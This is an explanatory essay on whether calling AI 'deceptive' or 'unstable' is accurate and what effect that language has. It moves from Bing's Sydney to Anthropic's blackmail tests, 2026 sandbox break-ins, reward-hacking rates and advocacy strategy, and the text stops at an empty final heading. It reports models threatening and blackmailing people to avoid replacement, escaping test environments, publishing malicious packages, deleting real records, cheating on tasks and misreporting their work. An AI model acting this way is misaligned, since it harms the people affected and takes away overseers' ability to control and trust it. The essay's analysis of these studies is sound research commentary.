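# Describing AI as Deceptive or Unstable to Alarm the Public: Does It Work, and What Harm Does It Do?

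## What does it mean to describe an AI as deceptive or unstable?

AI risk advocacy is the effort to persuade the public or governments that AI is dangerous and needs restraint. Its concerns include existential risk, the risk of human extinction or an equally permanent catastrophe. Some advocates describe AI systems in words normally used for bad or disturbed people, such as liar, schemer or unhinged. Many journalists and researchers who are not campaigning do the same. Defenders of this language think it is accurate, or that it gets attention the subject deserves. Opponents reply that it misdescribes software and excuses the companies that sell it, and that advocates who use it will lose credibility. An early and much-discussed case is "Sydney", a chatbot that Microsoft added to its search engine Bing in February 2023.

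### The Sydney episode

Microsoft opened the new Bing to a limited group of testers on 7 February 2023. Its chatbot ran on a large language model from OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT. Such a program learns from an enormous amount of text to predict which words come next. Users soon extracted a list of the chatbot's hidden rules and Microsoft's internal code name for it, "Sydney".

Some of the conversations went badly wrong. When a user asked for showtimes of the new *Avatar* film, the chatbot said the film was not out yet, insisted that the year was 2022, and finally told the user to apologise or stop arguing. The Verge's *Microsoft’s Bing is an emotionally manipulative liar, and people love it* (2023) collected this exchange and others, but cautioned that nobody could authenticate all of them. Marcus Hutchins, a British security researcher, got into much the same argument by asking about a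 different film. Marvin von Hagen, a student who had published the hidden rules, later asked the chatbot for its opinion of him, and it called him a "potential threat to my integrity and confidentiality". TIME's *The New AI-Powered Bing Is Threatening Users. That’s No Laughing Matter* opens with that case and also reports lines that the philosopher Seth Lazar recorded before they vanished from his screen: "I can blackmail you, I can threaten you, I can hack you". An Associated Press story, reprinted in the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI #1* (2023), reports that in a long conversation the chatbot compared the AP's reporter to Hitler and claimed to have evidence tying him to a murder in the 1990s.

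The coverage quickly settled on its vocabulary. On 14 February, Pringle (2023) used the word "unhinged", in quotation marks, in the headline *Microsoft’s ChatGPT-powered Bing is getting ‘unhinged’ and argumentative, some users say*. TIME wrote of "what appears to be an unstable personality". Tangermann used the phrase "loose cannon" in *Microsoft’s Bing AI Now Threatening Users Who Provoke It*, and The Conversation's *Gaslighting, love bombing and narcissism* took the terms in its title from the psychology of abusive relationships.

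"Unstable" can mean that a program behaves erratically, which Sydney plainly did, or that a person is mentally unwell, and a reader who accepts the first meaning may come to believe the second. "Liar" is a stronger claim, because a liar knows the truth and wants someone else to believe a falsehood. In the *Avatar* conversation, the chatbot gave a false date and defended it rudely, but this does not establish that anything in the system held the correct date and hid it.

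### A petition to unplug it

Around 15 February, a petition titled "Unplug The Evil AI Right Now" appeared on Change.org, and a user called Eneasz posted it on LessWrong, a forum popular with people who worry about AI. The neuroscientist and essayist Erik Hoel quoted from it in *I am Bing, and I am evil* and urged people to sign. Although the title blames the AI, the passage he quoted mostly blames Microsoft for caring more about a search engine's profits than about unplugging an AI that acts erratically. The petition's main argument is that leaving this AI running would set a precedent, after which "it seems increasingly unlikely that any AI will ever be turned off".

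Readers of the forum were mostly sympathetic to the worry but disagreed about the petition. One objected that even a temporary shutdown would hurt Microsoft's reputation (Google's share price had just fallen 8% after a small embarrassment with its own chatbot), while the chance of Sydney doing imminent harm was negligible. This commenter thought that the people advocates needed to convince would see the petition as crying wolf, and that it would be enough to point out that the chatbot was not doing what Microsoft wanted.

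A reply took on the word "negligible". Suppose companies release a series of systems, and system number *i* has probability *p<sub>i</sub>* of causing a catastrophe. If the risks are independent, the chance that at least one of the first *n* does so is

1 − (1 − *p*<sub>1</sub>)(1 − *p*<sub>2</sub>)…(1 − *p<sub>n</sub>*).

If each system carried a 1% risk, seventy systems would bring the combined chance of disaster to about one half, even though no single release looked alarming. So if the risks grow slowly, the disaster will probably come from a system whose own risk still seemed low, and asking whether each system is dangerous is the wrong way to decide when to stop. This arithmetic is correct, but it supports the petition less than it seems to. If Sydney's own risk was practically zero, unplugging it would barely reduce the total risk, and the case for unplugging it would rest on precedent.

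Another commenter made the precedent argument by comparing Sydney to the O-rings, the seals in the space shuttle's booster joints, which had behaved oddly in pressure tests in 1979, years before the Challenger explosion killed seven astronauts. In her book on Challenger, the sociologist Diane Vaughan described a "normalization of deviance", in which an organisation sees a part behave abnormally, nothing terrible follows, and the organisation comes to accept the behaviour. The objector's point about Microsoft's reputation then supports the other side, because a company will keep tinkering if admitting a flaw hurts it at once, while ignoring the flaw might hurt it, and only much later.

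The objections persuaded at least one signer to withdraw, and the signer concluded that people should not pounce on the first signs of trouble. Someone else suggested that the petition might be meant to fail, so that advocates could later say they had cried wolf and nobody came. Eneasz agreed and conceded that the petition "almost certainly won't change anything". Someone replied sharply that people dismissing a clearly false alarm proves little.

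Hardly anyone in this argument thought Sydney could do much damage. The disagreement was over how an advocate should treat a malfunction that has hurt nobody. Connor Leahy, who ran the AI safety company Conjecture, told TIME that Sydney was "a warning shot". A commenter under another LessWrong post that week, Hubinger's *Bing Chat is blatantly, aggressively misaligned* (2023), wrote that a warning shot is "a conclusion, not a fact or observation", since one person may see a warning where another sees a minor bug. That seems right, and it makes the choice of words important, because everyone could see the same screenshots and the alarm had to come from how people described them.

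### One exchange, four descriptions

Kevin Roose, a technology columnist at the New York Times, spent two hours with the chatbot on the evening of 14 February 2023. He published the transcript with a column, *A Conversation With Bing's Chatbot Left Me Deeply Unsettled* (2023). Early on he asked whether it wished it could change any of its rules, and it said no. He then brought up Carl Jung's notion of a "shadow self", the repressed part of a personality. The chatbot summarised Jung from a web search and replied that it did not know if it had one. Roose suggested that such a self might wish to see images or change its rules, and asked for an answer "as unfiltered as possible". The chatbot asked him to remember that "this is not the real me" and continued, "If I have a shadow self, I think it would feel like this". It then listed many wishes, including to break its rules, to escape the chatbox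 and to be alive. The Times put "I Want to Be Alive" in the transcript's headline without the condition that preceded it.

A writer can do three separate things with this exchange.

The first is agentive framing, wording in which the AI performs the action instead of being a tool or a product of someone else's action, as in "Sydney told Roose that it wanted to be free." Such wording need not imply much, since people say that a thermostat turned the heating on without believing that it has plans.

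The second is to give the AI a bad character. Roose compared Sydney to a "moody, manic-depressive teenager" and later to an "obsessive stalker". Both are cases of anthropomorphism, which means attributing human traits such as intentions, feelings or character to something that is not human. Anthropomorphism can also be flattering, as when a company calls its assistant caring.

The third is to try to frighten people. A fear appeal does this by describing a threat so that people will accept a recommendation. Roose wrote that he was frightened and had trouble sleeping, but reporting his own fear does not mean he was trying to frighten readers. He also told them that he had pushed the system out of its comfort zone, that it could not carry out any of the acts it described, and that it was not sentient.

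The table gives four versions of the exchange. The wording is invented, but the facts come from the transcript and press reports about the launch.

| Version | The event in one sentence | What it adds | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool | After a reporter asked for an unfiltered account of a hypothetical "shadow self", Bing's language model generated sentences about wanting to be alive. | The request, and the kind of process that produced the reply | Who released the system, and the fact that its makers could not explain the output |
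| Agent | Bing's chatbot told a reporter that it wanted to break its rules and be alive. | A short, natural account of the behaviour, useful for guessing what the system might do next | The reporter's prompting, the "if", and the company |
| Villain | Microsoft's unhinged AI confessed its secret desire to break free. | A motive and a moral verdict | The "if", the chatbot's disclaimer, and its inability to act on any such wish |
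| Company product | Microsoft gave testers a chatbot that produced talk of escaping its rules, after OpenAI had warned that the model needed more training. | People who made a decision, and what they knew at the time | The fact that nobody at Microsoft wrote or chose those sentences |

Describing the chatbot as a tool has its own bias, even though it looks neutral, because people expect tools to do what their makers designed them to do. Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, told Roose that he did not know why the chatbot had declared its love. Leahy complained to TIME that people think of computers as code that somebody wrote on purpose, which is "fundamentally not how AI systems work". Mowshowitz, on the other side, pointed out that Roose had supplied much of the drama. By his reading of the transcript, the chatbot declared its love after Roose asked it for a secret it had never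 told anyone. In his heading for that passage, Mowshowitz casts Roose as the one who lies and manipulates.

The company version rests on events outside the conversation. Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly warned Microsoft about rushing GPT-4 integration into Bing* relays a later Wall Street Journal report of OpenAI's warning. The programmer Simon Willison, in *This AI chatbot "Sidney" is misbehaving*, pointed to an earlier sign, a complaint posted on Microsoft's own forum on 23 November 2022 in which a user in India described the same arguing and gaslighting. Yet Mikhail Parakhin, who worked on Bing at Microsoft, wrote on Twitter that the chatbot had run in several markets for a year with "literally zero negative feedback of this type". A comment under Hubinger's post preserved his remark. Microsoft says it did prepare. HKCERT's *Microsoft launched Bing chatbot despite OpenAI warning it wasn’t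 ready* quotes an interview in which its chief executive, Satya Nadella, said the company had delayed the launch to build a "safety harness". The villain version omits all of this, so a reader who has only that version has no reason to ask about it.

Fear is independent of all four. The Verge called the chatbot a manipulative liar in a headline that also said people loved it. One fan wrote that Bing was "so unhinged I love them so much". A rival petition, *Save Sydney AI* (2023), described a "child like weirdo who has trouble following instructions", asked Microsoft to preserve it, and gathered 1,661 signatures. These writers gave the machine a flawed character without making it frightening. A flyer from the campaign group PauseAI, by contrast, warns of human extinction without calling any AI evil. It faults OpenAI and DeepMind for having no serious plan, and answers the objection that an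 AI would not want to kill us with "Let's hope so". Eliezer Yudkowsky's March 2023 article in TIME was more frightening than any of the Sydney headlines. His explanation there that humanity would not get a second try at controlling a superhuman intelligence did not depend on the machine being wicked.

### Who talks this way

Among campaigners, Hoel most clearly combines all three acts. He called Sydney "insane, openly malicious", and he stated his intent to alarm, writing that "panic is necessary" because people do not deal with threats to the species until they get worked up. He also believed what he wrote. In the same essay he conceded that Sydney was no global threat "today", and a week later he answered objections at length in *How to navigate the AI apocalypse as a sane person*, arguing that if something acts like an agent, it is an agent. But a sincere account can still be inaccurate.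 In the later essay he says Sydney tried to break up Roose's marriage "without any prompting", which is hard to reconcile with the request for a secret.

Most speakers give no such statement of purpose, and nobody can infer one from a lurid adjective. Erica Mealy, a computer scientist at the University of the Sunshine Coast, spoke of "personality disorders" and suggested shutting the experiment down. She may have been diagnosing, using shorthand, or hoping to shock. Claiming that someone meant to frighten people requires evidence, such as a stated aim, a strategy document, or proof that a writer left out caveats they knew about.

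Researchers often have a technical reason for their wording. "Misaligned", in Hubinger's title, means that a system's behaviour departs from what its makers intend. His opening paragraphs criticise how badly Microsoft and OpenAI seemed to have done the fine-tuning, the later stage of training that shapes how a model responds, even though "aggressively" sounds like a character trait. Karnofsky, in *What does Bing Chat tell us about AI risk?*, was as worried about catastrophe as Hoel but did not portray the chatbot as a villain. His best guess was that it was "acting out a kind of story it's seen before". He was disturbed instead that companies were racing to build systems they could not explain.

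Journalists use agentive verbs for chatbots partly for convenience, because a chatbot answers questions in the first person and reporters are used to quoting whoever answers. After Microsoft declined further comment, the Associated Press treated the company's chatbot as a spokesman, reporting that "Bing itself agreed to comment", a line that Willison (2023) saved on his blog. Yet the agency's own guidance tells writers to avoid gendered pronouns for AI tools and to remember that the people who build them have biases and aims.

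Companies describe their chatbots both as personalities and as products. The Verge observed that a chatbot with some personality wins affection, and Bing's scattered emojis through its replies and talked about its feelings. When it misbehaved, Microsoft's *The new Bing & Edge* switched to product language, saying that chats of fifteen or more questions can "confuse the model" and that the replies may depart from "our designed tone". The post added that this takes "a lot of prompting", so most users would never see it, which shifts some of the responsibility to the customer. Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, called it disingenuous to treat the failures as a matter of tone. Calling an AI a product therefore does not put blame on the producer unless the writer also says what the producer did.

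Critics of anthropomorphism want people and companies to be held accountable for what AI systems do. The privacy organisation EPIC argues that talk of AI systems as if they think and decide is technically wrong and lets large technology companies control the debate about regulation. In *Artifice and Intelligence*, Tucker (2022) announced that her privacy centre at Georgetown Law would stop using even the terms "artificial intelligence" and "machine learning" because, she argued, such language obscures human accountability. The worry is reasonable, though a writer can blame both the AI and the company. The technology journalist Benj Edwards called the AI a liar and held Microsoft responsible when he wrote that it was deeply unethical "to give a superhuman liar the authority of a $1 trillion company" (quoted in Willison, 2023).

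### Five things to measure

Asking whether such language is "effective" or "harmful" lumps together several outcomes that need different evidence and may not move together.

Accuracy depends on whether the systems do what the words imply, including whether they know and intend what they are doing. Opinion covers what people believe about AI and how much they care. The Sydney affair could have pushed opinion either way. In a discussion titled *How good/bad is the new Bing AI for the world?* on an effective altruism forum, one participant quoted the view that the chatbot was "a great educational lesson", and another feared that people would remember only that Microsoft had dealt with it and there was "nothing to worry about". Blame means whom people hold responsible after reading a particular wording. Experimenters can test this by changing the verb and keeping the facts the same. Trust concerns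 the advocates, and whether an alarm that comes to nothing makes people more likely to ignore the next one, as the petition's critics feared.

Policy is the hardest of the five to trace to anyone's choice of words. Within days of the bad publicity, Microsoft limited users to five messages per conversation and fifty per day. Headlines about an unhinged machine contributed to that publicity, but so did plain transcripts. The restriction was also one company's product decision, and Microsoft soon began to relax it.

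## Does the behaviour of AI systems justify such words?

Sydney wrongly insisted that the year was 2022. Whether that makes it a liar depends on how we define the word. People use "deceptive" to mean at least four things, each harder to prove than the last, and "unstable" to mean at least three.

### What "deceptive" can mean

A coding assistant that reports "all tests passed" when some failed has at least produced false output, which anyone can confirm by rerunning the tests. Every language model produces some false output, so in this sense all of them are deceptive, and calling one deceptive gives the reader no information.

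A stronger claim is that the output reliably misleads. If, over thousands of reports, the assistant often calls a failure a pass and almost never calls a pass a failure, its users will become overconfident, whatever the cause. *Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the difference with a tennis player who calls an opponent's good serve out. One bad call may be a mistake, and only a pattern suggests cheating. This claim therefore needs evidence from many trials, plus an estimate of how often honest error would give the same result.

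An even stronger claim is that the misleading output serves a goal, and that the assistant reports passes because it is rewarded for them. An experimenter can test this by changing only the reward. If the false passes disappear when passes are no longer rewarded, the reward was producing them.

The strongest claim is that a system intends to deceive, which is what most people mean by lying. Summerfield and colleagues want evidence that the system internally represents the facts accurately. An experimenter might find it by getting the right answer from the same system in another setting or by examining its internal workings. The experimenter would then have to show that the system gave the false answer because of what the listener would come to believe. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer. This text can suggest an intention, but it may only partly reflect the process that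 produced the answer.

These differences are blurred in one often-repeated story. In 2024 the historian Yuval Noah Harari told American television audiences about GPT-4, an OpenAI model that could not solve the puzzles websites use to keep out bots. He said it went to the errand service Taskrabbit, asked a human to solve one, and claimed to have a vision impairment when the human grew suspicious. Quanta Magazine's *Why Do We Tell Ourselves Scary Stories About AI?* (2026) compared this account with the testers' transcripts. The testers had told the model to use Taskrabbit, given it a false name and a credit card, dealt with the worker on its behalf, and nudged it when it lost track of the task. The model made up the vision impairment itself, so its output did mislead someone and serve a goal. But Harari left out that the testers had supplied the goal and the false identity.

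### What "unstable" can mean

In its mildest sense, "unstable" means that a system's output varies. Language models generate text partly at random, so the same prompt can produce a polite answer once and a rude one the next time. Testers can measure this variation by running the prompt repeatedly.

A model may also behave well at first and badly after a long exchange, as Microsoft said of Sydney. To show this, testers have to ask the same question early and late in a conversation and compare the answers. They also have to separate the effect of length from the effect of content, since conversations often run long because the user has been pushing the model.

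Saying that a model has a disordered mind is a much larger claim. For it to be true, the model must have a character that persists from one conversation to the next, and that character must have something wrong with it that randomness and long exchanges do not explain. Summerfield and colleagues doubt that models have a single character at all, because a prompt can make the same model play many different roles. They compare the model to an actor whose convincing performance as a gangster reveals little about how the actor behaves offstage. If they are right, a transcript of a model raving cannot support a diagnosis, and a transcript of a model being kind cannot support the claims some companies make about their model's character.

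### The blackmail tests

In May 2025 Anthropic published a safety report on its new AI model, Claude Opus 4. Testers placed the model in a fictional company and let it read emails showing that the company was about to replace it and that the engineer responsible was having an affair. In most runs, the model threatened to expose the affair. According to Fortune (2025), the testers built the scenario to leave the model only two real options, blackmail or replacement. The safety report added that the model "generally prefers" ethical means of preserving itself when they are available.

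A month later Anthropic published a larger study, *Agentic Misalignment*, which covered 16 models from several developers. The models received harmless goals, such as promoting American industrial competitiveness, and then met an obstacle that they could overcome only by doing harm. Nolan (2025), in *Leading AI models show up to 96% blackmail rate*, reports the results for five of them:

| Model | Developer | Share of runs with blackmail |
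|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | Anthropic | 96% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Google | 96% |
| GPT-4.1 | OpenAI | 80% |
| Grok 3 Beta | xAI | 80% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | DeepSeek | 79% |

In a more extreme scenario, the model could let a company executive die by cancelling an emergency alert. Most models cancelled it when they faced both replacement and a conflict between their goal and the executive's.

The researchers acknowledged that, in the experiments behind these numbers, they "forced models into binary choices between failure and harm", and that real deployments usually offer other options, such as talking to someone. They called the lethal scenario "extremely contrived". They also thought that similar behaviour in models from different companies pointed to a fundamental risk, and that the models had "calculated" harm as the best path.

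A rate of 96% is a conditional probability. The overall chance that a model blackmails someone is

*P*(blackmail) = Σ<sub>*s*</sub> *P*(*s*) × *P*(blackmail | *s*),

where *s* runs over all the situations the model might meet. Anthropic measured the second factor for one situation, which it had designed to make that factor high, and did not measure how common such situations are. If one deployment in a million resembled the test, a 96% rate would add slightly less than one case of blackmail per million deployments. That could still be a lot of blackmail if companies ran billions of them.

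Several headlines left out the condition that the models had to choose between failing and misbehaving. Live Science's *Threaten an AI chatbot and it will lie, cheat*, which also included the words "let you die", turned a result about a fictional executive into a prediction about the reader. The legal scholar Peter Salib takes the findings seriously as evidence about rogue AI, but he used "might" in his title (Salib (2025), in *AI Might Let You Die to Save Itself*). Lack of space doesn't excuse the omission. FOX 29's headline, *AI willing to let humans die, blackmail to avoid shutdown, report finds*, is twelve words long, as is the subtitle of *Good Models, Bad Choices*, on the same study, which keeps the caveat: "Anthropic made LLMs choose between failing and misbehaving, and they blackmailed executives."

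Blackmail is also a poor example of deception. The model threatened to reveal something it had read in the emails, and as far as anyone knows the threat was sincere. The tests are evidence that models will coerce people under pressure, but calling AI a liar requires different evidence.

### Real break-ins, and no cover-up

In the summer of 2026, incidents occurred outside the laboratory. On 21 July, OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had broken out of an isolated test environment. Nine days later, Anthropic published *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), which mentions OpenAI's disclosure and reports three break-ins by Claude models. In September, Anthropic disclosed a fourth and published a much longer analysis, *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*.

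In all four cases, testers had asked a model to break into a practice target and retrieve a hidden piece of text. They told the model it had no internet access, but a misconfiguration in an outside partner's test environment had left the internet open, and none of the instructions specified which systems were off limits. In the worst case, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package in the public repository that supplies most Python software. Fifteen outside systems installed it, all of them probably run by security firms that scan for such packages, and the model used leaked credentials to enter one firm's live database. In another case, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company with nearly the same name as its fictional target and deleted records there.

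Anthropic concluded that the models had been reckless, meaning that they kept pursuing the task even when this could cause harm. It also found "biased reasoning", a tendency to interpret evidence in whatever way let them continue. It found no attempt by the models to hide what they had done, and no goal beyond the exercise. Most of the behaviour it describes was dangerous but not deceptive. The models had followed their instructions much too far, whereas TechSpot's phrase "went rogue" suggests that they had abandoned them.

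People made several of the mistakes that led to the break-ins. Besides the open connection, a fault in Anthropic's set-up stopped an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 from giving up when it tried to do so after accidentally disabling its practice target. It tried seven more times before the run ended. Anthropic also says it was wrong to remove from Mythos 5's training some exercises that rewarded a model for accepting failure. But human error does not explain everything. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a separate case in which the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, had deliberately given Mythos 5 internet access, and the model took unauthorised actions there too. That case is not among the four in which Anthropic found no concealment.

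A lack of concealment does not make a model honest either. Mythos 5 kept writing that its surroundings were simulated, and Anthropic tried to find out whether this was a sincere error. When researchers showed fresh copies of the model each piece of evidence separately, the copies judged 79% of it to come from real systems. During the incident, the model had clearly labelled the evidence as real in about 1% of its actions. When researchers interrupted a replay to ask whether its actions might cause real-world harm, it admitted they might 13% of the time, and 27% of the time if the researchers described the answer as a private note that operators would not read. It contradicted itself under further questioning, so at least one of its answers cannot have been an honest report.

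These findings go beyond false output, because an answer that changes with its audience is the kind of evidence one would look for to show that misleading output serves a goal. But the effect was small, and the researchers found no sign that the model was explicitly aware of being dishonest. Their tools for reading its internal states gave only weak hints that it doubted its own story. The evidence therefore supports "reckless" well, but leaves open whether this one model was deceptive in what it said it believed. Anthropic was also judging its own product, and it has arranged for METR, an independent evaluator, to investigate.

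The same analysis contains good evidence of instability in the milder senses. One unreleased research model recognised that it was attacking a real company and stopped, which looked like good judgement. But when the researchers reran the episode from that point, it stopped within ten actions only 5.5% of the time. Reminders also lost their effect quickly. When the researchers told Mythos 5 to touch nothing outside its task, it stopped in 90% of replays if the reminder was the latest message, but in only 40% if the reminder had come three turns earlier. Because three turns is such a short gap, the model's own recent activity was probably influencing it more than the instruction. None of this requires a disordered mind, but it may be the more useful thing to know when deciding whether to leave such a system unattended.

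### How often "AI" cheats

Campaigners and journalists often make claims about AI in general, and some of these can now be checked against public test results. Gray Swan, a security company, launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026. It includes a test of reward hacking, where a system exploits a flaw in how its work is scored instead of doing the work properly. The test measures how often each of 20 models cheated while acting as an agent, carrying out tasks on its own, and averages the results over 25 scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) gives a figure of 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash, almost eighty times as high. Models from the same developer also differ. Two newer Google models, Gemini 4 Neon and Gemini 4 Hydrogen, cheated in 8.0% and 18.6% of runs.

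A single cheating rate for each model is still too simple. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with six leading models and about 20,000 agents. Agents that rarely cheated when alone cheated 94% of the time after seeing a teammate's cheat accepted. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others. If the rate can change that much while the model stays the same, calling the model a cheat leaves out much of the explanation.

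Still, the general claim has some support. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports that every model the institute checked attempted to cheat in some of its cybersecurity tests, and that more capable models were not clearly better or worse. It is accurate to say that AI systems sometimes cheat, but if a writer says only that "AI cheats", without giving a rate or naming the model, a reader may think of Gemini 3.8 Flash when the system in question is GPT-6.2 Astra.

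Reports from ordinary users seem less sinister. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* collects 3,607 public complaints about misbehaving agents. Nobody has verified the complaints, and a language model sorted them into categories. The most common label is "overeagerness", at 43%, while reward hacking accounts for 6%. About 79% of the complaints involved either no real damage or a recoverable loss, and 3.4% involved irreversible or critical harm.

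Cheating means breaking the rules of a task, and it is deception only if it gives someone a false belief. A student who openly uses a forbidden calculator cheats without deceiving anyone. Faisal describes an agent that was supposed to free space in a shared file store. It deleted a file that another team was still using and finished without filing a report. The agent may have been concealing the deletion, or it may not have registered anything worth reporting. Summerfield and colleagues raise this objection to an earlier study that reported "spontaneous deception" by a model working for a fictional car maker. The model failed to mention a questionable request during an audit, but it may never have classed the request as unethical.

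AISI uses the word "cheating" carefully, without necessarily implying deceptive intent. When its researchers later asked models about their conduct, the models called it wrong less than half the time, which the institute says may reflect "genuine misunderstanding". In *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*, The Next Web turned this into the claim that most models "would not admit" having done anything wrong, which implies that they knew they had.

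A model that cheats may also lie by giving a false account of its work. The forum post *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) describes a possible case. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 seemed so honest that peralice first suspected that the automatic graders had flagged it wrongly. But on checking, peralice found that the model had claimed to use different numbers from those in its code, and that the difference mattered. In one test, the model also cheated in 34% of runs normally and in 7% when told that the test measured behaviour. Its predecessor's rate barely changed, from 57% to 53%. These findings come from a couple of days' work, and peralice calls them very tentative. But they are the right sort of evidence, because they compare the model's reports with its actions, and its behaviour under different conditions.

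Cheating deserves concern even when it involves no lying. Anthropic built a simplified simulation of an attack that OpenAI's models had carried out on the AI company Hugging Face. None of the released Claude models it tested carried out the attack, but a version that Anthropic had deliberately trained to exploit scoring flaws did so in 38% of runs.

### The dispute over mental language

Researchers themselves write that models "scheme", "pretend" and "understand". By "scheming" they mean covertly and strategically pursuing goals that people did not intend. Summerfield and colleagues, who work at AISI, compare research on scheming to attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes language. The chimpanzee Washoe signed "water bird" on first seeing a swan, and her trainers thought she had combined the two signs to describe it. The psychologist Herb Terrace later recorded every exchange with his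 chimpanzee, Nim, and counted the signs. He found that trainers had been prompting Nim without realising it, and that Nim's longest "sentence" was a string of repeated requests for an orange. Funding for ape language research collapsed after he published these findings.

They see the same faults in work on scheming. Researchers rely on striking anecdotes, often leave out control conditions, and rarely specify what would count as scheming. In one study, researchers instructed a model to answer dangerous questions wrongly, found that it did, and warned governments about models that hide their abilities, although the result also fits the hypothesis that models simply follow instructions. In other experiments, the behaviour sounds alarming because of the cover story. A model that wavers between finishing a task and obeying an order to shut down sounds more threatening than one that wavers between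 recommending two desserts under equally contradictory instructions, though the structure is the same. They also criticise the blackmail tests for their contrived scenario.

The criticism dates from July 2025, and parts of it are out of date. Vaid compared conditions across thousands of agents and fixed the plan in advance, and the break-ins of 2026 happened on real systems, so nobody can now dismiss cheating or recklessness as a handful of anecdotes. The criticism holds up much better on intent, because even Anthropic, with full access to its own model, could not settle what Mythos 5 believed. High stakes are a good reason to take precautions before there is proof, as supporters of stronger language sometimes argue, but a writer who describes weak evidence as proof misinforms the reader.

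A better reply is that the mental words themselves are defensible. One can say that a chess program wants to protect its queen, and use that to predict its next move, without supposing that it feels anything. On this functional view, a belief is any state that guides action as beliefs do, whether or not the system is conscious. Summerfield and colleagues accept that this stance may be reasonable, but they object that many studies use the words without justifying them.

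The break-ins show how a study can justify such words. Claude Opus 4.7 wrote that its target was a real company, and told researchers that it had permission to attack. If "it believed it had permission" is a good description, more proof that the company was real should not change the model's behaviour, while signs that access was forbidden should stop the attack. Anthropic tested both predictions. The model acted against the company's system in about 69% of reruns under the original conditions, and in 67% when a record showed that the business had existed for years. A notice forbidding access reduced the figure to 23%, and most of the remaining activity was reading. A direct prohibition from the operator reduced it to zero.

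The same method can show that a description is wrong. Anthropic said in July that the models appeared to attack real targets because they believed the targets were simulated. At one point in the Mythos 5 episode, stronger evidence that the target was real raised the share of replays in which the model said it might be real from about 11% to 88%. The model still went ahead about 45% of the time in both cases, and only an unambiguous statement that the target was live deterred it from that route. Anthropic now says it should not have made such strong claims about what Claude believed based on what Claude said. The July wording had made the model look more innocent, so careless mental language can excuse a system as well as condemn it.

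It is harder to say whether a model can want to survive. Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate and AI pioneer, told a London audience in 2025 that a chatbot which copied itself to another server "really doesn't want to be shut down". Quanta Magazine traced the story to an experiment in which researchers had ordered the model to pursue a goal at all costs and told it that "nothing else matters". Hinton said he had relied on a passage in Anthropic's safety report. He defended his conclusion by arguing that an intelligent agent that can set its own subgoals will realise it has to survive to achieve whatever goal people gave it, so nobody needs to give it a wish to live.

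Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, answered that intelligence need not work like this. A person asked to fetch coffee does not start accumulating resources and making sure that nobody can stop them. Her example shows that having a goal does not automatically lead to self-preservation, though an AI agent might still try to preserve itself. But she also said that if people give these systems access to their bank accounts, the effects could be catastrophic "even if they're just role-playing".

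## Why do some advocates want to alarm the public?

Someone can doubt that any AI system lies or wants to survive and still want the public to fear what companies are building. Advocates who want this give four main reasons, often several at once: fear is the fitting response to a real danger, people ignore quiet warnings, tolerating small failures leads to large ones, and companies will not restrain themselves. Most of these reasons don't depend on calling the AI deceptive.

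### Candour

Nate Soares is president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit whose leaders expect smarter-than-human AI to kill everyone if anyone builds it with methods like today's. His *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger* (2025) urges people who share his fears to say what they believe "loudly and often". He seems to regard fear as a by-product of informing people, based on three premises. First, the speaker sincerely thinks that AI will probably kill everyone. Second, anyone who understood and believed this would be afraid, so a listener who stays calm has either disagreed or missed the point. Third, speakers owe listeners, especially lawmakers, their real opinion instead of a milder one.

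Soares judges advocates by whether they have "straightforwardly named the key issue", not by how much they frighten people. He says they can do this politely when talking to a senator who disagrees. He calls it cowardly to talk about terrorists and bioweapons when one's real worry is superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human. Advocates can name that worry without describing AI as deceptive.

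Critics say Soares is dodging a trade-off between honesty and effectiveness, but he answers that honesty is also effective. At a dinner with an elected official, he encouraged the other guests to speak their minds, and the boldest concern any of them raised was that future AIs might help Iran with nuclear material. The official replied that superintelligence might wipe out humanity, and that this could start in as little as three years. Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky also asked about seven national security professionals to endorse their book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Five gave strong praise and one gave a qualified statement.

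Soares acknowledges that this evidence is selective, since most elected officials and most people who work in AI declined to comment. It shows that blunt talk does not always repel serious people, but not that bluntness persuades better than caution, because nobody sent the same people a cautious book. A survey of an audience he addressed at Harvard comes closer to measuring persuasion.

Political outcomes are even harder to interpret. SB 1047 was a California bill that would have required AI companies to file annual safety reports. Soares had advised its drafters to say much more about extinction. The legislature passed a weakened version, which the governor vetoed. One of the drafters concluded that an even milder bill might have survived, while Soares concluded that asking for annual reports about something that could kill everyone looks "fishy". He concedes that they both interpreted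 the veto to fit what they already believed.

MIRI has a policy of candour. In *MIRI 2024 Communications Strategy*, Duleba states the goal as a worldwide shutdown of frontier AI development. She argues that because legislators normally compromise, they will pass strong enough laws only if they understand that misaligned superhuman systems "will kill everyone, including their children". She gives three reasons for saying so bluntly: other groups already take the diplomatic route, audiences notice when someone is manipulating them, and a softened message could not motivate so drastic a step. MIRI accepts that people may take its staff less seriously or stop inviting them as a result.

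The line about children is as frightening as anything journalists wrote about Sydney, without attributing a personality to the machine. MIRI also chose not to build frightening demonstrations, saying that the work did not suit its strengths and that the capabilities it fears most "can't really be shown in a demo" until it is too late.

Advocates who speak candidly will not all say the same thing. One commenter on Soares's post, who put the risk nearer 25% than 90%, could not honestly call for the whole enterprise to stop without saying what kind of stop. The commenter drew a comparison with Iranian leftists who were sure that the Shah's regime had to end, and who learned that a great deal depended on how it ended. Another commenter warned against treating a claim as obvious when the listener does not find it so, because the listener will wonder whether the speaker takes them for an idiot.

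### Attention

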